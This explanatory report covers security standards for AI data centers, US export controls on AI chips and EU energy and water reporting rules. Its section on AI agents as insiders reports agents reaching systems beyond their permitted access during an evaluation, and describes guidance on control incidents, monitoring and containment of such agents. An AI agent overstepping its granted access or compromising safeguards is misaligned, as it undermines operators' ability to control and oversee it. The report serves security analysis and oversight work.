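Guo and Tomlinson recommend screening requests and using logs of requests and answers to detect attacks. An auditor could test this by sending a known pattern of suspicious requests and checking whether anyone notices. But the logs are sensitive because they contain whatever users typed.

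Inference is easier to protect in other ways. A finished model needs no training checkpoints, and an operator can keep the software unchanged if it is willing to give up frequent updates.

### AI agents as insiders

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had reached systems they were not meant to reach during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. A data center's threat model should therefore include the AI workloads it runs. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of their defenses against foreign states to help against misaligned AI too, but the March 2026 version of their standard has no measures specifically for it.

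In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. It defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. The practices include securing the monitoring systems, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking containment before agents resume work. An auditor could test the last of these by asking who approved the restart after an incident and what evidence that person had.

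### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research organization, published a common scale for AI security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand.

| Level | Should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional attackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
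| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. The researchers identified 38 ways to attack model weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, and suggested safeguards for each security level.

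An auditor cannot directly test whether a site would withstand an attacker with a billion dollars. Someone has to translate the security level into safeguards, and other experts have to agree that those safeguards are sufficient. At the NIST workshop in July 2026, Jair Aguirre presented RAND's work on a standard for SL3. SL3 is relevant to many more companies, because criminals and dishonest employees threaten even developers that are not a priority for any foreign state.

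### The SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard contains 43 controls from 10 families in the catalogs it adapts. It is deliberately incomplete, and sites would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. For example, chip designers must include security features before sending a design to the factory, so buyers can't wait until the chip goes on sale to ask for them.

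The standard keeps the entire development network separate from the internet. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and engineers cannot write and run code there interactively. Each enclave must fit within one facility.

The building requirements draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors that prevents a second person from following them in. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material.

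At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five staff clearances needs a continuous escort. These rules would slow maintenance, because some piece of hardware on the example campus would fail about every 30 minutes. Even if technicians group repairs into a few visits, the site will need many people with the highest clearance.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. In this respect the draft is weaker than ISO/IEC 27001 or FedRAMP, which rely on outside assessors.

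### Which standards can an auditor test?

| Standard | Scope | Status | Can an auditor test against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 | Computing environment of an AI data center | Draft; comments closed September 2026 | No, it offers analysis and general recommendations |
| RAND SL1–SL5 | Protection of model weights | Published 2024 | Only after someone translates a level into controls |
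| SL5 standard | AI sites that face top-priority state attacks | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Partly; some requirements lack values |
| RAND SL3 standard | Protection at SL3 | Presented July 2026 | Not from the workshop presentation alone |
| CAISI framework | Entire AI data center | In development | Not yet |
| NIST COSAiS | AI systems and their uses | Series of overlays in development | In principle, because the overlays adapt testable controls |
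| AI Controls Matrix | AI services, including models and applications | Version 1.1 | Yes, with numbered audit steps |

CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Tomlinson presented its planned framework at the workshop, which NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) links to the US AI Action Plan's call for new technical standards. The framework is meant to cover the whole site, including the building and staff that SP 800-239 leaves out.

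NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) adapt SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI, such as generative models and agents. They could help an auditor examine the software on the campus, but they are not written for the server halls or the networks between chips.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has gone further toward practical auditing. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* pairs each control in its AI Controls Matrix with steps for the auditor. For the control on audit policies, the auditor first confirms that the company has policies specifically for model assurance and tracks their versions. Two auditors could probably agree on whether a company passes, but a company could have excellent policies and still leave its management controllers open to intruders.

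All of this guidance is voluntary, but it may become mandatory. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's commentary on SP 800-239, notes that earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements, as SP 800-53 did through FedRAMP.

### From a control to an auditor's evidence

SP 800-53 control SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information, and to test its defenses at an interval it chooses. The SL5 standard adds a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave. Even if every other safeguard fails, removing a model should then take too long to be practical. The standard does not specify a rate, since this depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants to resist an attack:

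maximum rate = size of the model in bits ÷ required time in seconds

At 16 bits per weight, the model with 405 billion weights takes up 6.48×10^12 bits. The developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 205 kilobits per second to make copying the model take a year. But a thief could compress the model first. Developers often run models with 4-bit weights and lose only some quality, so a careful developer would base the cap on the 4-bit copy.

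| Outgoing cap | Time to copy with 16-bit weights | Time to copy with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 205 kilobits per second | 1 year | 3 months |
| 51 kilobits per second | 4 years | 1 year |

The enclave can send out 51 kilobits per second, or about 6,400 characters of plain text. This would be enough for researchers who need summaries of experiments, but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need.

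The cap would also obstruct training across several sites. Each weight has its own gradient, so one uncompressed exchange of gradients could be as large as the model and take as long to send. Anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues list the effect on distributed training as an open question.

An auditor testing the cap at the example campus could ask for the following evidence:

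1. The developer's calculation, including the size of the smallest useful copy and the name of the person who approved the cap.
2. A diagram of every connection out of the enclave, which the auditor checks by following the cables. The management network belongs on the diagram, and two links that each run at the full cap would halve the time a thief needs.
3. The design of the limiting device and a record of changes to it. If an administrator can raise the cap with a software command, the protection is not physical.
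4. A live test, in which staff send harmless data as fast as they can and the auditor measures what arrives outside.
5. Traffic totals for the whole audit period, and the results of the company's own exfiltration tests.
6. A log of every drive that left the enclave, with its contents and the approvals for its removal. One unrecorded drive could carry the whole model.

An experienced security auditor could do most of this with ordinary methods. The hardest part is confirming that the diagram and the drive log are complete. SOC 2 auditors face the same difficulty with a list of badge changes.

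A cap on outbound data only protects large files. A description of a better training method may fit on one page and leave the enclave in under a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers such secrets with a separate five-level scale. Its main defense is compartmentalization, which limits each person to the knowledge they need.

### Is SL5 worth the cost?

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not buy enough security on their own because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits might not suffer until the war began. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that do not. As evidence, Nevo cites a Google DeepMind plan that aimed for only SL2, even for models that could substantially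 help someone cause mass casualties.

Nevo proposes that the US develop the tools needed for SL5 facilities and decide later whether to use them, rather than move every AI system into such a facility now. The case for starting early is fairly strong, since chips and buildings take years to prepare and the need could arise quickly. The case for requiring SL5 everywhere is weaker because Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars in funding, and RAND warns in a study of security regulation that overly strict rules could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

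The SL5 standard may not be ready in time. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a change of course, automated research will likely arrive before SL5.

Some of the necessary capabilities belong to governments, so money alone would not be enough. A private employer can interview an applicant's references but cannot conduct a full government clearance investigation. The most secure network encryption devices are available only to the US government and its contractors. Nevo also wants intelligence agencies to warn companies about threats and stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. A company could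 therefore implement all 43 controls and still have little basis for claiming SL5.

Researchers also disagree about whether overlays can achieve this level of security. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside". They favor special-purpose designs with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies a similar approach to SL5 sites that only run finished models. Its design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

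RAND believes companies or governments could build such sites today with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the sites are so restrictive. Nevo also recommends starting with small inference sites, which would let engineers test the safeguards before anyone spent tens of billions of dollars. These sites would not solve the harder problem of securing training, which is harder because researchers must change their code, bring in new data and replace broken machines, and each of these gives an attacker another way in.

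## What does US export law demand of data centers?

The security standards for AI data centers described so far are voluntary, but the US government can impose similar requirements on data centers in other countries because it controls exports of the chips they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who needs a license to export advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to those licenses. An operator in Malaysia, for example, may have to meet an American security standard to get its chips.

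BIS's authority continues after a chip leaves the US. Its regulations cover exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. They also cover many chips that factories abroad make with US technology. BIS restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and extended the controls to more countries a year later. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China.

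### The Validated End User program

In October 2024, BIS opened its Validated End User (VEU) program to data centers. A supplier may otherwise need many separate licenses to equip one site. Under the program, the government would examine a data center once, and suppliers could then ship to it under a general authorization (BIS, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 2024).

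BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an applicant must submit, including the data center's current and potential customers, its business ties to military organizations, and its plans for cybersecurity, logging and staff security. The applicant must estimate how much computing power each use requires and show how it will keep Chinese equipment out of the building. It must also sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

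A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviews the application. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the committee considers the company's record of following export rules, its relationships with other companies, and whether the host government has given assurances about how the chips will be used. A company therefore needs some help from its own government to qualify.

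If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter that names the permitted items and sets conditions. One condition might limit how much computing power the data center can provide to customers from countries of concern. The operator must report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and what it uses the computing power for. US officials can visit to check.

These visits depend on the operator's consent, because US officials have no general legal power to enter a building in another country. An operator that refuses a visit risks losing its status. The operator neither chooses nor pays the reviewers, which avoids one weakness of commercial audits.

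BIS also requires companies that reexport chips to an approved data center to report the quantities, and requires the data center to report its inventory. If the figures don't match, BIS knows that chips may be missing. Comparing them would not reveal chips that the operator secretly bought from someone else.

### Supplement No. 10 as a data center standard

In January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of some model weights. It also split the data center program into universal and national versions, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Universal status was for companies from the US and close allies that wanted to build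 in several countries. National status generally depended on an arrangement between the US and the company's own government.

The conditions for both are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, one of the few detailed AI data center standards written into law. Its 19 paragraphs cover ownership, chips, permitted uses, buildings, software and staff.

The supplement starts from FedRAMP High, the strictest security level for cloud services sold to US agencies, and adds nine controls from NIST's catalog. These include round-the-clock guards, a security operations center, and tests in which people try to get into the building. Server areas must not have windows. The site must also have either roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

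An independent assessor (3PAO) must attest every year that the data center meets the NIST requirements. The assessor must have already completed a FedRAMP High certification. This is stricter than the first SL5 draft, which lets a company's own security chief approve the site.

Every February 1 and August 1, the company must report how many chips of each type it has bought, moved and installed at each facility. The report must account for chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. The company must keep its compliance records for five years, tell BIS if it fails to meet any requirement, and cooperate when BIS audits its records and buildings.

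Hardware failures make this accounting harder. At one failure every 30 minutes, the operator of the example campus will record about 8,800 between reports. If a quarter of them require a new chip, the operator would write off about 2,200 chips. A dishonest operator could record another 300 working chips as broken and sell them, which would raise the number of write-offs by only 14%. The supplement therefore also requires verifiable procedures for disposing of chips.

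The strictest rules apply to export category 4E091, which covers the unpublished weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The company must store these weights on devices that no other organization uses. It must also review every interface that gives direct or indirect access to the weights. For each interface, it must decide how much output the legitimate purpose requires, monitor the output, and enforce a limit.

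If an interface's limit would allow someone to extract the weights within six months, it may provide access only through a narrow application programming interface (API), which accepts a fixed set of requests. For a model with 405 billion weights at 16 bits each, the corresponding rate is:

6.48×10^12 bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds = about 411 kilobits per second

If a thief could compress the weights to 4 bits each, the rate would be about 103 kilobits per second. A popular chatbot sends out far more than either figure, but the supplement would still permit it if users could only submit questions and receive answers through a secure API. This makes the supplement more practical for a commercial service, but less protective, than the SL5 standard's physical cap on everything that leaves an enclave. The six-month test also applies to each interface separately, so ten interfaces running just below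 the limit could together release the model in about 18 days.

The company must not give unescorted access to the data center to anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. People who have worked for companies based there need extra vetting for continuing ties. The company also needs a vetting plan for anyone who can access its computer systems, but the supplement does not explicitly exclude the same people from that access. This is odd, because a remote administrator can do more damage than most people who walk through the server hall.

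BIS can revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide, deny it chips or export licenses, and seek other penalties under US law. Revocation would not remove chips the company had already installed, but it could prevent it from adding to or replacing them.

An experienced auditor could test much of this, because windows, guards, chip counts and output limits are all observable. Other requirements, such as a "credible plan" to respect human rights, leave more to judgment. The supplement does not mention checkpoints or the traffic between chips. At 40% utilization, a run on the example campus would still be below 10^26 operations on day 11, so a checkpoint saved then would fall outside the special rules for category 4E091.

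### A standard that never took full effect

A company had to meet Supplement No. 10 only if it wanted VEU status. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 15, 2025, but BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. They had a year to meet the supplement's paragraphs on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS was therefore not enforcing the security paragraphs when their deadline arrived in January 2026. In February, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and set up a replacement, but it withdrew the final rule in March, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported.

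The text of the supplement was still in the regulations in August 2026, and by then the legal position was even more confused. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes a May 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. However, GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding probably had little practical effect.

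BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission removed category 4E091. Without that category, the supplement's limits on training, storing and accessing the most advanced models have nothing to apply to.

It is unclear whether any data center ever obtained VEU status. BIS said it would list approved sites by name and location in its regulations. Neither its January 2026 chip rule nor its May 2026 guidance mentions an approved site, though neither document needed to. Supplement No. 10 is therefore useful as a draft for future standards but provides no evidence about whether its requirements work or what they cost.

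### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

While the security standard for other countries went unenforced, BIS relaxed its policy on exporting some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau.

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each number. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Each chip on the example campus has a TPP of 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, so BIS would still presume against licensing its export to China.

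The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay US orders. The total performance of the chips it ships to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total performance of the same product it has shipped to US customers.

An independent laboratory in the US must also review every shipment, although it can test a representative sample that it chooses itself. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. If BIS withdraws its approval of the laboratory, the exporter has to find another before it can use the case-by-case policy again. The tests can show that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but not where they go afterward or who uses them.

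BIS relies largely on information that the exporter collects from the buyer. The exporter must submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers and a list of any intended cloud users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The exporter must also confirm that no military user will have remote access. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

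These conditions are much less specific about the data center than Supplement No. 10 is. The exporter must describe the site's physical security, but the rule does not require annual attestation by an outside assessor, particular security controls or regular chip counts. BIS can still refuse an application if it finds the description unconvincing. But the published security requirements for a data center in China are looser than those BIS wrote for friendlier countries a year earlier.

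### From buying chips to renting them

Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did, so supplying these chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company still required a license.

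Under the guidance, "bona fide" data center operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that the guidance did not define "bona fide".

It also left the subsidiary free to rent chips from a Malaysian operator. BIS had said in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it would have needed a license to buy.

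BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across one data center or several that work together over a network.

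For the example campus, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

Those 300 chips are 0.3% of the campus. At 40% utilization, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold therefore allows ordinary cloud business but would prevent a customer from training a leading model on one site without a license. A customer could rent 300 chips at each of ten sites, but if it connected the sites to train one model, they might count as linked data centers.

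The rule also covers changes after delivery, so an operator that installed its chips for local customers needs a license once it rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies. Operators already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until January 19.

A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the supplier files reports. The table shows how the rules would apply to the example campus in different places.

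| Location and owner | License because of the destination or owner? | License if Chinese companies rent more than 300 chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, US owner | No | No |
| Germany, German owner | No | Yes |
| Malaysia, US owner | No, if the supplier files reports | Yes |
| Malaysia, Malaysian owner | Yes | Yes |
| China, Chinese owner | Yes, and BIS would presume refusal | Already needs a license |

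### Checking who the customers are

In its November rule, BIS requires data center operators to do "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

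Suppose a Singaporean company wants to rent 2,000 chips on the example campus. The operator would need to identify the company's ultimate parent and ask whether the company plans to resell the capacity, because the rule also covers indirect access. The operator should repeat the check during the contract, since a Chinese company might buy the customer. An auditor could examine each customer's ownership records, look for a contract clause on resale, and add up the chips assigned to customers with Chinese parents.

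These checks work best on companies that are open about their ownership. A shell company with a paid local director could pass many of them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US policymakers were scrutinizing Alice Huang of Megaspeed, a Chinese company, as a potential Chinese government asset. It also cites reports that she had helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The allegations show how much trade customer checks have to cover.

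The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social networks use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running, but it usually cannot see the customer's code. The customer could also switch the same chips from recommending products to training a language model within hours.

### Is export licensing a good way to regulate data centers?

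The main advantage is that BIS can make its demands before the operator has any chips, when a refusal could stop the whole project. A bad SOC 2 report, by contrast, comes when the data center is already running. Operators also need new chips every few years, which gives them a reason to keep following the rules. The US can do this without waiting for a treaty or for each country to write its own standard.

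BIS has less power over a data center once the chips are in place. Its threat of "future export restrictions" is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much less so for one that has all the chips it wants. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, which could punish companies that did nothing wrong.

Heavy demands may also push buyers toward other suppliers. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it. If Chinese chips become good enough, an operator could avoid American conditions by buying them. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips risked violating US export rules, but BIS would struggle to enforce those rules against a company that no longer needed American technology.

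Frequent rule changes make it hard for operators to invest in compliance. A company that began planning for Supplement No. 10 in January 2025 would have learned four months later that BIS would not enforce it, and then waited another 18 months for the formal rescission. The way the government made the November rule may add to the uncertainty. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before. Morrison Foerster also thinks that some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access could be challenged.

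Export law is also poorly suited to some of the risks that an AI standard might address. It exists to protect US national security and foreign policy, so it focuses on who gets the chips. A data center with loyal staff, an accurate inventory and no Chinese customers could meet almost every condition while its tenant trained a dangerous model.

The biggest limitation of these rules is that they do not cover data centers in the US, where most of the largest ones are. A US company that buys chips at home and installs them in Texas is not exporting them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required US companies with universal status to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US, the only country where they need no export license to install it. The November rule has the same gap. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 of the example chips in Malaysia, the operator's supplier needs a license,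 but if it rents them in Texas, the rule does not apply.

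## What do energy, water and cybersecurity laws require, and who checks?

Energy and cybersecurity laws mostly apply to a data center because of where it is or whom it serves, whether or not it is used for AI, while US export rules apply because of its chips. Some energy and cybersecurity laws also let officials enter the building without the operator's consent, which BIS cannot do abroad.

### What EU data centers report

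The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report every year to a European Commission database. The figures include total energy and water use, renewable energy and reused waste heat, according to *Data Centre Silence* (2026), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

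The example campus, at 150 megawatts, is 300 times the threshold. If it ran at full load all year, its computing equipment would use about 1.31 terawatt-hours and the whole site about 1.58. All EU data centers together used around 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), so this campus would add more than 2% to that total.

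An operator that rents out space may not know how much electricity its customers' machines use. A European Commission draft from March 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, would let such an operator estimate how much of its floor area the figures cover. Sites that exclusively support defense and civil protection do not have to report.

Many operators have not reported as required. *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* (International Institute of Refrigeration) summarizes the Commission's first analysis, in which about 770 sites had reported, some 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000. But *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who said that 770 sites had to report and only half did so in 2026. The 770 in the second account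 may be the number of sites that reported earlier, not the number required to report. If about 385 of more than 2,000 sites reported in 2026, the rate would be below 20%.

Even the number of sites is uncertain. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch agency that collects the data lists 104 data centers, while the industry association counts 186 above the threshold. Only 44 of those 186 had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (The News International, 2026), which describes the Netherlands as one of Europe's more transparent countries.

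### The A to G rating

On September 21, 2026, the Commission adopted a rating scheme that turns the reported figures into a public label like those on refrigerators. It had planned to present the label in June but postponed it amid a dispute over nuclear power, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026). The law firm Linklaters writes in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) that a revised draft in July added a separate indicator for nuclear energy.

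Each site gets one letter grade for PUE, the measure of electrical overhead, and another for water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of fresh water a site takes in per kilowatt-hour used by its computing equipment. The limits below come from the March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) and are unchanged in the July draft. The other two columns show these limits applied to the example campus at full load.

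| Class | PUE | Total power of the campus | WUE (liters per kWh) | Fresh water used by the campus each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 172.5 MW | Up to 0.1 | Up to 131,000 m³ |
| B | Up to 1.25 | Up to 187.5 MW | Up to 0.2 | Up to 263,000 m³ |
| C | Up to 1.35 | Up to 202.5 MW | Up to 0.4 | Up to 526,000 m³ |
| D | Up to 1.5 | Up to 225 MW | Up to 0.6 | Up to 788,000 m³ |
| E | Up to 1.7 | Up to 255 MW | Up to 0.8 | Up to 1.05 million m³ |
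| F | Up to 1.9 | Up to 285 MW | Up to 1.0 | Up to 1.31 million m³ |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 285 MW | Above 1.0 | Above 1.31 million m³ |

With a PUE of 1.2, the campus would be in energy class B. To reach class A, it would have to cut the power it uses for cooling and conversion from 30 megawatts to 22.5. Its water class depends on the cooling system. A sealed loop that reuses the same water could reach class A, while a system that cools by evaporation might use several times as much water. Seawater does not count as fresh water, so a campus on the coast could use it for cooling without lowering its rating.

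PUE can also get worse when a site uses less electricity to do the same work. If the campus replaced its chips with ones that did the same work on half the electricity, and the overhead fell from 30 megawatts to 20, the site would draw 95 megawatts instead of 180. But its PUE would rise to 95 ÷ 75 = 1.27, and it would drop to class C. The Commission may consider an indicator for the efficiency of the computing equipment when it reviews the scheme.

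The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, may still be able to block the scheme. They had two months to object, a period that ended on November 21, 2026, if counted from the day of adoption. Either institution can extend it by another two months, but it is unclear whether either has done so.

### Who checks the figures

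The database generates each label automatically from what the operator reports. The Commission wants the software to warn operators about implausible entries, and national authorities can examine the reports first. No independent party has to visit the site or read a meter. The operator can report in the database that a third party has certified its measurement procedures, but this is optional.

Small measurement choices can change a rating. Suppose the operator of the example campus counted 6.6 megawatts of fan power and electrical losses as computing power. The total would still be 180 megawatts, but the reported PUE would be 180 ÷ 156.6 = 1.149, enough for an A. The July draft makes this harder by requiring operators to measure computing energy at the rack, after most of the losses occur. An auditor could confirm within a day or two that the meters are in the right place.

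The Commission must review the scheme by December 31, 2028, and Linklaters says the review may consider options including partial certification or auditing of the reported data. Banks and public buyers that base decisions on the first labels will therefore be relying on unaudited figures.

Outsiders cannot easily check instead. The March draft keeps each site's figures confidential except for what appears on the label, to protect the operator's commercial interests. Lighthouse Reports asked for the full figures under freedom of information laws in all 27 member states. The newsroom's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that efficiency ratios hide how much electricity and water each site uses, and that withholding the totals breaches a treaty on access to environmental information.

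Operators have a reason for secrecy, because a competitor who knew a site's computing energy and chip type could estimate how many chips it had. But a town deciding whether its water supply can support a data center needs to know the site's total water use, since even a class A campus of this size could still use 131,000 cubic meters a year. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from checking the operator's report against other evidence.

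### Objections to the rating

The technology industry's main complaint is that sites in very different climates are rated on the same scale. The trade association CCIA gives the example of Finland and southern Spain in its statement *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). The Commission's answer is to state on the label how hot the location is and to publish a document explaining how climate affects PUE. CCIA replies that the document does not change a site's letter grade.

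This objection is weaker when the label is used to compare data centers in the same area, one of the scheme's stated purposes, because their climate is similar. An investor choosing between Finland and Spain could be misled about which operator is more competent, but not about which site uses more electricity for cooling.

CCIA also points out that saving water can increase energy use. Evaporative cooling often needs less electricity than fans and chillers, so a site that gives it up may improve its water class but worsen its energy class. The label's separate letters for water and energy at least show this trade-off. Which choice is better depends on the location, and readers must judge that themselves.

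Mereu raises a different problem, which is that operators can offset power from coal or gas by buying guarantees of origin, certificates showing that someone generated a given amount of renewable electricity. The March draft required the certificates to match the site's consumption in 15-minute periods, where certificates for such periods existed. The July draft moved this condition from the basic indicator to a stricter one, which the label shows separately. Certificates cannot improve either letter, because neither depends on the source of the electricity, but they can make the renewable share on the label higher than that of the power the site actually draws.

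### From labels to limits

A class G site can legally stay in class G. The Commission is considering minimum standards that would change this, and its public consultation closes on December 14, 2026. Under the proposed limits listed by Mereu, by 2030 existing sites would need a PUE below 1.5, and all sites would have to keep their WUE at or below 0.4 and use only renewable energy. New sites would need a design PUE below 1.3 and an actual PUE below 1.4 within three years of opening.

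The example campus would easily meet both PUE limits, but the average European data center, with a PUE of about 1.6 by the European Commission's estimate, would not. The Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), and Parliament and the Council would still have to negotiate it. The EU also wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft agreement to speed up construction, under which any green commitments would be voluntary.

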